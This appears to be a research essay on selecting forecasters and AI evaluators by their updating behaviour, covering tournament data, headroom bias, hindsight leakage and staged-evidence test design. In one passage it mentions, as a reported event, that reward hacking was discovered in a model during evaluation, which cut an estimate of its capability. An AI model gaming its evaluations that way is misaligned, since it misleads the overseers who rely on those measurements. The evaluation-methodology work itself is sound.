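Selectors have to choose between updating and other criteria, so they need to know which predicts accuracy best. In the chapter *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Springer, 2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein compared more than a dozen criteria on the same 515 people. They again measured each criterion on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other, except for tests and biographical facts, which don't depend on the questions and needed no split. The outcome is error, so a positive correlation means that higher values of a criterion go with worse forecasts.

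| Criterion | Correlation with error averaged over all days | Correlation with error of last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Track record (past error) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Error of first forecasts | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Proxy score of first forecasts | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Size of changes | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Frequency of changes | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Excess movement | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.27 | −0.22 |
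| Subject knowledge | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | not given |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | −0.06 |

In the first column, updating predicts accuracy much better than credentials do, but less well than track record or the accuracy of first forecasts. This is a problem for the proposal to screen evaluators by how they update, because one of the methods it would replace, checking candidates' first answers against a key, does better here than any measure of updating. The other method, looking at credentials, does as badly as the proposal's supporters would expect.

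The first column is a little unfair to updating. Its outcome is averaged over every day a question was open, and with only two forecasts per question, the first one stood for a good part of that time. The outcome therefore partly consists of first forecasts, which gives measures of first forecasts an advantage. The second column removes this advantage by using only final forecasts. The figure for update frequency strengthens to −0.44, ahead of the proxy score and close to the accuracy of first forecasts. This column is probably more relevant to organisations that only use an evaluator's final report, though frequent updaters' last forecasts also tended to come later.

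Excess movement has the best theoretical justification of the updating measures in the table, but it predicts later error less well than the simpler measures. It was stable across halves (0.85) but correlated at only 0.30 with later error. Atanasov and Himmelstein also tried treating too little movement as a fault equal to too much, as one would to score departures from Bayesian behaviour, and the correlation fell to 0.23. The measure also counts the final jump to the correct answer, 0% or 100%, so someone who ends up confidently wrong gets a high score for that reason alone. Some of the 0.30 may therefore reflect ordinary inaccuracy.

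### Credentials and thinking styles

The project required volunteers to have a bachelor's degree or be about to get one. The correlation of 0.01 for an advanced degree therefore comes from comparing people with one degree to people with more, and doesn't show that education is useless. The result for self-rated expertise is harder to explain away. People rated their own expertise very consistently (0.97 across the two halves), but their ratings had no relation to their accuracy.

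Atanasov and Himmelstein also reviewed 89 correlations from 16 earlier papers, in which other credentials predicted accuracy little better. In one study, doctors who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than outside doctors. The h-index, which counts a researcher's influential publications, was unrelated to accuracy in one medical study and weakly related in another. Political experts whom governments and journalists consulted more often tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). This makes Forum AI's preference for evaluators with public reputations look risky, although overconfidence about world politics may not carry over to judging whether a model's answer is fair.

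Results for education were inconsistent even within one later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. More education was associated with slightly better forecasts among volunteers (−0.13) but hardly at all among paid online workers (−0.03). Scores on open-mindedness questionnaires showed the same pattern, at −0.15 among volunteers and 0.00 among paid workers. In the Good Judgment data, the figure for open-mindedness was −0.10.

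Other self-descriptions were no more useful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, had earlier found that "foxes", experts who draw on many perspectives, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. In the tournament, scores on a questionnaire about this trait were not reliably related to accuracy. People who described themselves as conscientious did slightly worse than others (0.13). Atanasov and Himmelstein conclude that selectors should pay more attention to what people do and less to what they say about themselves. For open-mindedness, that would mean looking at how often someone revises a forecast.

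I think this is the best argument in the literature for measuring updating, but it supports observing behaviour in general.

### Choosing people before the answers are known

Track record and first-forecast accuracy both need answers, which for auditors may never come. Proxy scores don't. They replace the unknown answer with the consensus of the group:

proxy score = 2 × (forecast − consensus)²

If the consensus is 70%, a person at 40% scores 0.18 and a person at 65% scores 0.005. The reasoning behind it is simple. When an event's true probability is q, someone who forecasts p should expect a Brier score of

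2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so it is the same for everybody. Differences in skill affect only the first part, which equals the proxy score if the consensus equals q. If the consensus is badly wrong, people who share its mistake get better proxy scores. The tournament's consensus was usually good enough. It combined recent forecasts, gave more weight to frequent updaters, and moved the result towards 0% or 100% because averages tend to be too cautious.

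Atanasov and Himmelstein tested which measures a selector should use when no answers are available. They put the proxy score, the updating measures, the tests and the credentials into a single LASSO regression, which shrinks every coefficient and drops any measure that doesn't improve the prediction enough. They ran it twice, using each half to predict the other.

The proxy score of first forecasts had the largest coefficient in both runs, at 0.137 and 0.098. The closeness of people's first forecasts to 0% or 100% had the second largest in size (−0.060 and −0.042), with bolder people doing better once the regression allowed for their distance from the consensus. Update frequency had a modest coefficient (−0.031 and −0.033). The coefficient for the size of changes was near zero in one run (0.004) but larger in the other (0.040). The coefficient for fluid intelligence was close to zero, and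 the method dropped political knowledge, open-mindedness, degrees and self-rated expertise.

The size of a forecaster's updates adds little once the proxy score is known, because the two have a correlation of about 0.6. People who start far from the crowd tend to make large changes later. Update frequency hardly overlaps with the proxy score, so it remains useful. A selector who doesn't have the answers could therefore do quite well by recording candidates' first forecasts and how often they update them.

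However, proxy scores can't identify the person who is right when the group is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge this and suggest combining proxy scores with other measures. The problem could be serious in AI evaluation, because auditors who have all read the same report from a developer may miss the flaws it omits. If only one auditor on a panel spotted such a flaw, that auditor would get the panel's worst proxy score.

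### Has anyone replicated this?

Good independent evidence shows that forecasting skill persists. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among volunteers and 0.54 among paid workers. The evidence on updating is narrower, because every correlation for updating in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review comes from the Good Judgment Project. Even within that project, the results depend on the analysis. The correlation between how often forecasters updated and their error was −0.32 in the review but −0.49 in an earlier paper that used different seasons and inclusion rules.

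Newer papers use the same data. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, adopts the chapter's ranking of criteria and uses frequency to weight forecasts, without testing whether the ranking is right. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score over 55,000 written explanations of forecasts for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying, and combined the scores into one measure of quality.

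A further test used one season to predict the next, which is harder than splitting questions from the same period. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the correlation in accuracy falls from 0.74 between random halves to roughly 0.45 between seasons. Past accuracy was still the best predictor of how people would do in the following season. Explanation quality predicted accuracy about as well as behavioural measures such as the size of forecast changes. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones, but a first screen may only need to identify the weak ones. Human raters of the same explanations favoured longer ones, and their ratings were less closely related to accuracy.

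Scoring written explanations is another alternative to screening candidates by how they update, and it requires only one judgement from each candidate. AI evaluators already write explanations as part of the job, so an organisation could score the ones it has on file.

There is less evidence on models as evaluators. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities an AI forecasting agent gave while it researched questions. On 229 questions, one version's average Brier score fell by a fifth between its first and last recorded forecasts, but improved little on average in the last quarter of the research. The agent also became more confident during its research, but greater confidence did not always mean better forecasts. So revising helps this agent on average, much as it helped people in the tournament. These results don't show whether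 a selector can use the way models revise to decide which of them to trust.

### How much carries over to AI evaluation

The tournament's simple updating measures do not measure updating quality, because they do not account for the evidence each person had. A proper measure, using evidence of known strength, might still beat first impressions, but the tournament did not test one. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) comes closer by comparing language models' revisions with shifts in a human crowd's forecasts as new information appeared. This comparison is in effect a proxy score for changes, and it too depends on the crowd being right.

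The advantage of small changes may also depend heavily on most things staying the same for months. On 73% of the tournament's questions, timing mattered and the status quo held, which favours the steady downward drift discussed earlier. There, the coefficient for the size of changes was 0.087, and the regression explained 16% of the differences in accuracy. On the remaining questions, the coefficient was 0.028, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the regression explained only 3%. That estimate is rough because fewer people had answered enough of those questions.

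In AI evaluation, important evidence often arrives all at once. The discovery of reward hacking cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by about half, and an evaluator who had responded with a series of small adjustments would have been wrong for longer. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in clinical trials, where data arrive in a few very informative steps. A red-team result or the discovery of a contaminated test is more like a trial readout than a slow change in public opinion, so I don't expect preferring evaluators who make small changes to help much.

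Update frequency would be less informative about evaluators whose employer requires a new probability after each piece of evidence. The tournament volunteers decided how much work to do, so frequency separated the diligent from the rest, but the employer's requirement removes most of that difference. Frequency would remain informative about evaluators who work unsupervised, such as outside red-teamers who can decide whether to retest an attack after a model changes.

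Small revisions can also mean something different in professional settings. Atanasov and colleagues cite research in companies where experts adjusted statistical models' forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, and large ones improved them. One possible reason is that the experts made small adjustments to look attentive. Volunteers competing only on accuracy had no such motive, but paid evaluators might, particularly if they learned that frequent, small revisions counted in their favour.

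The forecasters were also an unusual group of self-selected generalists, predicting elections, wars and treaties mostly without inside knowledge. The main analysis left out anyone who had updated on fewer than ten questions. When Atanasov and colleagues lowered that threshold to two questions, the sample grew to 832 and the coefficient for the size of changes fell from 0.098 to 0.057. Applicants for an evaluation job will include people who hardly ever revise anything, and the size of their changes will be measured from very few observations.

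The case for the proposal therefore depends on the job. Where answers arrive quickly, such as when a second person can repeat an attack, an organisation should score people against those answers, and the tournament gives little reason to prefer updating. First answers on a screening test are a reasonable substitute if there are enough of them, but the correlation of 0.62 rested on dozens of questions per person, far more than most one-hour assessments could include. Updating is most likely to be useful for screening auditors, because nobody can compile a track record for them and a panel of three or four is too small for a trustworthy consensus. However, auditing is also the job least like forecasting elections, so the tournament's findings are least likely to apply to it.

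## Separating updating skill from a good starting point

The tournament's best forecasters made small changes largely because they started close to the right answer. A selector who rewarded improvement would have marked them down for starting well. The same problem arises in a staged-evidence test, which reveals a case piece by piece and asks for a new probability after each piece. Someone who gives the right answer 90% before seeing any evidence can gain at most 10 percentage points, while someone who starts at 50% can gain 50. The gap between a person's first probability for the right answer and 100% is their headroom.

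Headroom matters little if the selector knows how strong each piece of evidence is, because the log-odds error formula works from any starting point. In most real cases the strength is unknown, and selectors are likely to measure how far each candidate moved towards the truth instead.

### The ceiling on measured improvement

The computer scientists Jenkins and Cardei, in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, calculate how tightly headroom limits one measure of that movement, the update slope. Take a test with four stages, the first of which offers no evidence. Plot the probability that a candidate gives the right answer at each stage, and draw the straight line that fits the four points best. The slope of this line is a kind of average gain per stage. For four points it works out as

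slope = 0.3 × (fourth − first) + 0.1 × (third − second)

If the forecasts never move away from the truth, neither difference can be larger than the headroom, so the slope can't exceed 0.4 times the headroom. A candidate reaches this limit by keeping the same forecast at the second stage and moving to certainty at the third. The cap is therefore 0.04 per stage for someone who starts at 0.9 and 0.20 for someone who starts at 0.5. Dividing the total gain by the three steps would give caps of 0.033 and 0.167, which are just as unequal.

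The condition is easy to break. A candidate who goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 1 and 1 has a slope of 0.08, twice the cap, because the second forecast was bad. In Jenkins and Cardei's data, only 34% of individual sequences never moved away from the truth. Even a good updater's forecasts will sometimes move away from it, because evidence is sometimes misleading. The cap is more useful for a candidate's average over many questions, where most of the dips cancel out.

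### Two candidates

Suppose Dan goes from 0.9 to 0.95 on the right answer, and Eve goes from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | Start | End | Raw gain | Gain as a share of headroom | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Eve | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.39 |

Eve's raw gain was six times Dan's, but their gains were similar as a share of headroom. Dan covered half of the distance to certainty, and Eve covered 60%.

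Neither comparison shows who updated better. If both of them saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, Eve's 80% was exactly right and Dan should have gone to 97%. If the ratio was 2.1, Dan was right and Eve overreacted.

Dividing by headroom also introduces a bias towards people who start high, at least when the evidence points the right way. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a perfect update from 0.9 covers 73% of the headroom, while a perfect update from 0.5 covers 60%. Raw gain has the opposite bias, so it favours Eve, who started lower.

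### Seven language models and forty questions

Jenkins and Cardei tested seven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their main pool had 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold, all settled after the models' training data ended. The models saw each question first with no evidence, then with neutral background, then with a short summary of facts, and finally with further facts and some analysis. Each model gave three forecasts at each stage, and the researchers averaged them.

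A language model wrote two versions of the evidence. It wrote one with access to each question's outcome and instructions not to reveal it, and the other, the blind version, without that access.

| | Writer knew the outcome | Writer did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability on the right answer, no evidence | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| Average probability on the right answer, all evidence | 0.687 | 0.566 |
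| Average slope as a share of its cap | 0.34 | 0.085 |
| Link between gain and final error, ignoring the start | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Link between gain and final error, controlling for the start | −1.78 | −1.66 |

The same models on the same questions looked about four times as responsive when the writer knew the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei had searched the version written with that knowledge for explicit giveaways, such as phrases that showed hindsight, and found them in only 1.67% of cases. The writer may still have picked and strengthened facts that pointed the right way. A more innocent explanation, which they can't rule out, is that some questions depended on facts that emerged shortly before the questions were settled, so a writer who didn't know the outcome had weaker material.

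The models reached only 27% to 41% of the cap with the hindsight evidence and 2% to 13% with the blind evidence, but their starting points still distorted comparisons. With the hindsight evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o finished with almost the same Brier score, but GPT-4o's slope was a third steeper. Haiku had started closer to the truth, at 0.577 compared with GPT-4o's 0.533.

The last two rows of the table come from regressions that predict a model's final Brier score (on the 0 to 1 scale) from its gain on a question. The gain is the average per stage up to the third stage, so it doesn't include the final forecast. With the blind evidence, a gain of 0.1 per stage went with a final score about 0.05 better. Among forecasts with equally good starts, the same gain went with a final score about 0.17 better. The first figure is smaller because a bad start leaves more room for a large gain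 but also tends to leave the final forecast worse.

This result is easy to overinterpret because, among forecasts that start at the same place, a larger gain just means a better third forecast, and a good third forecast will usually precede a good fourth one. When Jenkins and Cardei used only the gain between the second and third stages, the coefficient was −0.60 after controlling for the starting point. They treat the association as predictive of final accuracy and don't claim to have isolated updating skill.

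### Why the models could not be ranked

Controlling for the starting point made the general link between gains and accuracy clearer, but anyone choosing an evaluator needs to know which candidates are better. None of the slope-based measures could show this on the blind evidence. The models' slopes ranged from 0.003 to 0.025, and ranking the models by raw slope put 15 of the 21 pairs in the wrong order compared with their final scores. With so few models, this result could be due to chance.

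Another measure adjusted the improvement in a model's discrimination for the model's starting score. It ordered 18 of the 21 pairs correctly on the hindsight evidence but only 11 on the blind evidence, about what chance would give. The 18 may overstate how well the measure works, because it was the best result among five measures tried on seven models.

One reason for the failure is that final Brier scores depended far more on the question than on the model. In the main pool, the question accounted for 85% of the variation in these scores, and the model for 0.5%. If candidates work on different cases, their scores will mostly reflect which cases they got.

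The effect of the starting point also changed from pool to pool. Models with worse starts gained more in the main pool and in a second one about counts of conflict events, but gained less in a third pool from established forecasting platforms. Three of Jenkins and Cardei's nine advance predictions failed, and all three were about this relationship. A selector therefore has to estimate the correction for the starting point from their own test instead of reusing one from somebody else's.

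### How hindsight gets into the evidence

Real documents have the same problem as specially written summaries if somebody collects them after the outcome is known. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran Google searches on 393 settled questions and restricted the results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that point. A box of related stories beside one 2016 article mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A model had a Brier score of 0.11 on the 0 to 1 scale when it read the leaky pages, against 0.24 when it read clean ones.

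*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared search results saved before events with results from the same searches run afterwards. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the saved results, and 0.137 and 0.080 with the later results from two search services, both with date filters on. Lower scores are better, so the later results alone would have made the model look like a far better forecaster.

Even when dates are correct, hindsight can affect which old pages a search engine shows. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022. The top five results included a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer whom few others had heard of.

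A person who turns an old audit into a test case could make the same kind of selection. In experiments from 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had, and all rated how relevant each fact was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students told of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Across several such stories, learning an outcome raised the probability people assigned to it by an average of 11 percentage points, and they were largely unaware of the effect.

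The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. Using a blind writer takes little effort, so a selector can do it before the question is settled.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can produce large gains after a bad start, even when headroom plays no part. A first forecast depends partly on luck. If a candidate misreads the question and gives an unusually bad number, their next number will probably be better, whether or not they learned anything from the evidence. Selecting the most improved candidates therefore partly selects people who were unlucky at the first stage.

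Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) show in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that even when the first and last scores are pure noise with the same spread, the correlation between the first score and the change is −0.71. This happens because the change is the last score minus the first, so a higher first score makes the change smaller or more negative. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest pressure benefited most, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under a better analysis.

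A similar problem arises in studies of human belief. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), people estimating how common various misfortunes are seemed to update more after good news than after bad news, but differences in their priors accounted for this. The bias remained when people judged their own risk. Critics argue that this too is a statistical artefact, but Garrett and Sharot (2017) dispute that.

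### Remedies from education and medicine

Education researchers have long had to compare classes that start at different levels. In physics education, the most common remedy is normalised gain, which is the share of headroom used above for Dan and Eve:

normalised gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

*Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* (Hake, 2001) gives the example of a class that goes from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 of a possible 56 points, for a normalised gain of 0.34. Hake surveyed 62 physics courses and found that normalised gain was not significantly correlated with starting scores, so it seemed a fair way to compare the courses. Courses with active discussion averaged 0.48, and traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23.

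Later researchers disagree about whether normalised gain is fair. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, studied 4,551 students and concluded that it favours groups that start high. An earlier study of 38 classes had found a correlation of 0.63 between starting score and normalised gain, but *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), which covered many more institutions, found no correlation. The bias is more certain for probability forecasts, because the arithmetic for Dan and Eve produces it even when everybody updates perfectly.

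Normalised gain is also unreliable on single questions. A candidate who slips from 0.98 to 0.90 scores −4, enough to cancel several excellent updates. A selector can reduce this problem by averaging the first and last forecasts separately over all questions before dividing, as Hake did with whole classes.

A constant share of headroom also doesn't prove that people improve in proportion to it. Stroke researchers had reported that most patients recover about 70% of the function they lost. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, simulated patients who each gained 33 points on a 66-point scale, with scores capped at 66. The correlation between starting score and recovery was −0.90, which looks like proportional recovery even though none of the simulated patients recovered that way. An easy test on which many candidates score near 100% would create the same impression.

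Medical statisticians have concentrated on regression to the mean. In 1962 Oldham proposed comparing the change with the average of the first and last scores, instead of with the first score alone, so that a lucky or unlucky first score would not by itself create a correlation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* explains that this method in effect tests whether the scores have spread out or drawn together. When Jenkins and Cardei applied Oldham's method to their hindsight panel, the correlation between models' starting points and their gains went from −0.55 to −0.02, so the apparent advantage of a bad start was probably an artefact.

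Oldham's method describes a whole group, so it can show that starting points are distorting the results but can't correct any one candidate's score. It also fails when the group was chosen for its starting scores. Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, simulated weight-loss studies that admitted only people above a certain weight. In every simulated study, the method indicated that the treatment's effect depended on starting weight, although no such dependence existed. Adding an untreated control group reduced the false positive rate to about 5 to 7%. An organisation would have the same problem if it shortlisted people by their first answers and then studied how much they improved on those answers. Its control group would be candidates who answer twice with no new evidence in between.

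A third method, from the statistician Blomqvist, subtracts the effect of noise directly, but the selector must know how noisy the first score is. Jenkins and Cardei could estimate the noise from their three forecasts per stage. It made up only 4% of the variation in starting points, and the correction barely changed their result.

### From models to people

The cap on the slope follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any evaluator. The other findings come from models and apply to human evaluators only under certain conditions.

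The hindsight inflation would carry over to human readers if they respond to slanted evidence roughly as the models did, which seems likely. But the fourfold figure comes from one pool of questions with evidence from one family of models, and a human writer might slant the evidence more or less.

The benefit of controlling for the first forecast depends on how consistent people's first forecasts are. A researcher can check a model's consistency by asking it the same question three times, but people remember their earlier answers, so repeating a question mostly tests their memory. If people's first forecasts are noisier than the models', regression to the mean will be a bigger problem, and a simple control for the first forecast will leave more of it uncorrected.

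People also have to revise a number they have already committed to, while the models seem to have answered each stage from a fixed prompt, with no earlier forecast to revise. If stating a first probability makes people reluctant to change it, the link between their starting points and their gains could be quite different from the link in the models.

But human applicants probably differ from one another more than seven leading models do. A test that couldn't rank the models might still separate good human updaters from bad ones, though someone would have to try it.

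### What a screener should do

A screener should first measure an evaluator's starting point by asking for a probability before showing any evidence. A single answer is a poor measure. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends that pain researchers assess patients several times before treatment, and a screener can likewise average first forecasts over many different cases.

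The next step is to condition on the starting point by comparing each candidate with others who started at about the same place. Suppose that candidates who start near 0.9 finish at 0.94 on average, and those who start near 0.5 finish at 0.70. If Dan's and Eve's figures are averages over many cases, Dan finished 0.01 above the average for his starting point and Eve finished 0.10 above the average for hers. Conditioning can mislead when first forecasts are noisy, as *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* warns. If specialists usually start higher than generalists, a specialist who starts at 0.6 probably had bad luck and will move back up toward the specialist average. Specialists would then look like better updaters than generalists with the same start, even if they aren't.

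The screener should then report the starting point and the adjusted gain separately. Dan still ends up assigning the right answer a 95% probability, compared with Eve's 80%, so an organisation that needs sound judgement on familiar material should prefer Dan. Eve's adjusted gain matters more if the work will keep producing evidence that nobody could have anticipated.

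## How to build a test that reveals evidence in stages

Using evidence of known strength can avoid the headroom problem, but such evidence is usually artificial, so the test becomes less like the evaluator's job.

### Choosing the material

The classic test uses two urns of coloured balls. The participant knows what each urn contains, sees balls drawn one at a time from one of them, and after each draw estimates the probability that it is the bluer urn. If both urns are equally likely at the start, and one is 60% blue and 40% red while the other is the reverse, each blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each red ball cancels one blue. For the draws blue, blue, red, blue, blue, the correct answers are 60%, 69%, 60%, 69% and 77%. This answer key is indisputable, but because the urns' contents determine how strong each piece of evidence is, the test doesn't measure whether participants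 can work that out for themselves, which is most of an auditor's job.

Resolved forecasting questions are much more realistic, because candidates have to judge the strength of real news or findings. But nobody knows the correct update, and a single outcome can't reveal it, because even a perfect update sometimes makes the Brier score worse. A designer can compare candidates' revisions with a crowd's, but this only works if the crowd is right.

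With enough cases, outcomes can show whether a candidate's steps are too large on average. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests models this way, using biological hypotheses that real experiments had settled. It groups revisions that start from similar beliefs by size, then checks how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be true. Suppose a candidate starts at 50% on a set of claims, and half of the claims are true when a document doesn't change that belief. When a document leads the candidate to multiply the odds by 4, 80% of the claims should be true. If only 67% are, the odds should only have doubled, so the candidate's steps are twice as large in log-odds as they should be. The benchmark has 2,000 test cases in each of three fields, which is feasible for a model but not for a job applicant.

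A simulated evaluation file resembles real work while allowing exact scoring. The designer invents a model, a developer and a set of documents, and decides how often each finding turns up when the claim is true and when it is false. Those rates determine the correct update. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes a similar experiment with people. Participants read a scenario with two possible explanations, then saw coloured balls drawn with odds that depended on which explanation was true. The colour matching the true explanation had a 45% chance of appearing, the other colour 30% and white 25%. A test for evaluators would replace the balls with documents.

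With simulated files, an experienced auditor may lose marks for relying on their knowledge that a finding is rarer in practice than the file claims. Simulated files still look like the best core for a test of evaluators. Test designers can add a few resolved cases to check whether people who do well on invented documents also do well on real ones.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The best-known quick test of forecasting skill includes an urn task. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes this one-hour test, which combines short cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. Test scores explain 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy on a wide variety of events. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters, and two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile.

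The share of variance in forecasting accuracy that the test explains depends on the version. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, gives over 60% for an earlier version of the full test and about 40% for its cognitive tasks alone. The 40% is more relevant to someone who needs to select evaluators quickly, because the forecasting questions in that version took a month or more to settle. The 75% also looks high next to the roughly 56% that a long track record explained in the Good Judgment tournament. A one-hour test could explain more than a long track record if its figure is corrected for luck in the accuracy it predicts, so the two figures may not be comparable.

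The urn task has eight items of five draws each. Helmer (2026), in *Bayesian Update*, analysed the easier of its two versions and found that performance on it had a correlation of 0.44 with forecasting accuracy. This is direct evidence that people who update well on evidence of known strength also tend to forecast better. The tournament's counts of changes could not provide such direct evidence.

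But some of the 0.44 probably has little to do with updating. Helmer's *Denominator Neglect* (2026) describes another task in the same test, which requires no updating. People choose between lotteries of gold and silver coins. The right choice is the lottery with the higher share of gold, but many people are drawn to the one with more gold coins in total. When Helmer removed the part of forecasting accuracy that the best lottery items predict, the urn task's correlation with the remainder was 0.29. The urn task therefore explains about 8% of the variation in accuracy that the lotteries leave unexplained, compared with 19% of the total variation when used alone. Some people who do badly with urns may be uncomfortable with proportions.

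General intelligence doesn't fully explain the remaining 8%, since *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* found that Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. A designer should still include a few minutes of lottery questions in any staged-evidence test. If the staged cases add no predictive power beyond those questions, they aren't worth the hour they take.

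### Choosing tasks as the candidate goes along

An adaptive test chooses each task based on how the candidate did on earlier ones, as some university entrance exams do. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the same set of tasks in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*. They first gave every task to 170 people recruited on Facebook, who also forecast 15 quantities that change over time. Combined task scores correlated at about 0.7 with forecasting accuracy. In a second sample of 1,194 people, the correlation was 0.67, even when the researchers scored people with settings estimated from the first sample.

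The full set took about 103 minutes. A subset of the tasks that gave the most information per minute took 17 minutes and still correlated with accuracy at 0.61. Adding two longer reasoning tests raised the correlation to 0.67 and the total time to 38 minutes. The urn task was among the most informative overall, but it took six minutes on average, while the lotteries took two or three.

The adaptive procedure starts everyone on the task most informative about an average person. It then estimates the person's skill, chooses the remaining task that should reveal most about someone at that level, and repeats. Merkle and colleagues simulated this with the records of 146 people who had already finished all the tasks. The correlation passed 0.5 with the lotteries alone and stopped rising after about an hour. Most people got nearly the same tasks in nearly the same order, so a fixed short list would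 have worked almost as well.

The tasks gave more information about weak candidates than strong ones, and *Telling the Future* makes the same point about the full test. An organisation can use such a test to reject people who are likely to do badly, but should be cautious about using it to rank the best. It would also need to check the results against performance in evaluation work, because these correlations are all with forecasting performance.

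### Asking the question the job asks

After each document, you can ask evaluators about the underlying state ("does this model contain a hidden backdoor?") or about a future result ("will the next attack succeed?"). The two questions are closely connected, but people make different mistakes on them.

*The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports an experiment with imaginary firms. A good firm's share price grows by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0. Participants saw one month's growth and gave either the chance that the firm was good or the growth they expected next month. The correct answer to both questions is the same number, since a 70% chance of a good firm implies expected growth of 70. When participants estimated the chance that the firm was good, 61% of answers moved too little and 24% too much. When they forecast growth, 40% moved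 too little and 54% too much.

The gap comes mainly from shortcuts. People left their prior unchanged in 30% of answers about the state. Of the forecasts, 20% were 100 or 0, as if the participant were now certain about the firm, and another 12% repeated the growth figure just shown. Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because the gap hardly changed when the researchers showed people their own answers about the state while they forecast.

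A candidate who seems too cautious when judging which urn a sample came from might overreact when predicting the next result. Auditors mostly judge underlying states, so their test should ask about those. A red-teamer deciding whether to try an attack again is making a forecast, so a test for red-teamers should include forecasts.

### Setting the prior

The designer can either give candidates a prior or ask for one. If the designer gives one, for example by saying that 20 of 100 similar audits found a problem, the correct answers are the same for everyone. The test also shows whether candidates neglect base rates, as long as the priors in different files aren't all 50%. If the designer asks for a prior, as *Fooling Yourself* did, the test shows what candidates believe before they see any evidence, but the correct answers differ from person to person.

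Giving evaluators a prior can also make them discard real knowledge. When *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* told models to start from 50%, the true share of supported hypotheses, their calibration improved slightly but they got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The same could happen to a specialist whose first impression of a case is more accurate than the base rate. It makes sense to include some files that state a base rate and some that don't, and to ask for a first probability in both. Someone who reads "20 of 100" and writes 35% has made an error, but the designer can still score their later updates from 35%.

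### Writing and ordering the documents

Each document should contain one finding, so that a bad revision can be traced to it. For resolved cases, someone who doesn't know the outcome should write the documents, because hindsight slants them. The documents should differ in strength and direction. If most of them support the claim, a candidate who always raises their estimate will look perceptive. Some should contain findings that are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, like the white balls in *Fooling Yourself*, to catch candidates who feel obliged to react to every document.

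Real documents often overlap, as when three news stories repeat one leak. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* allows for this by raising each likelihood ratio to a power below 1. In one comparison it used a power of 0.35, which shrinks a ratio of 4 to about 1.6. Test designers can avoid the problem more simply in a simulated file by telling candidates that each finding's frequencies hold regardless of the other findings.

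The order of independent documents often affects the final answer, though it shouldn't. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models acted as jurors. Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and rose when the evidence came in an order that formed a coherent story. If all candidates see the same order, the designer can't tell a poor reader from someone misled by the sequence. The designer can distinguish them by shuffling the order from file to file and giving half the candidates the reverse order.

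The answer screen also matters, because in many laboratory tasks changing a number takes more effort than leaving it alone. Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024) reports that the extra effort doesn't fully explain why many people revise in occasional jumps. Still, a designer can easily remove the difference by clearing the answer after every document and requiring a new one.

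### Scoring one audit file

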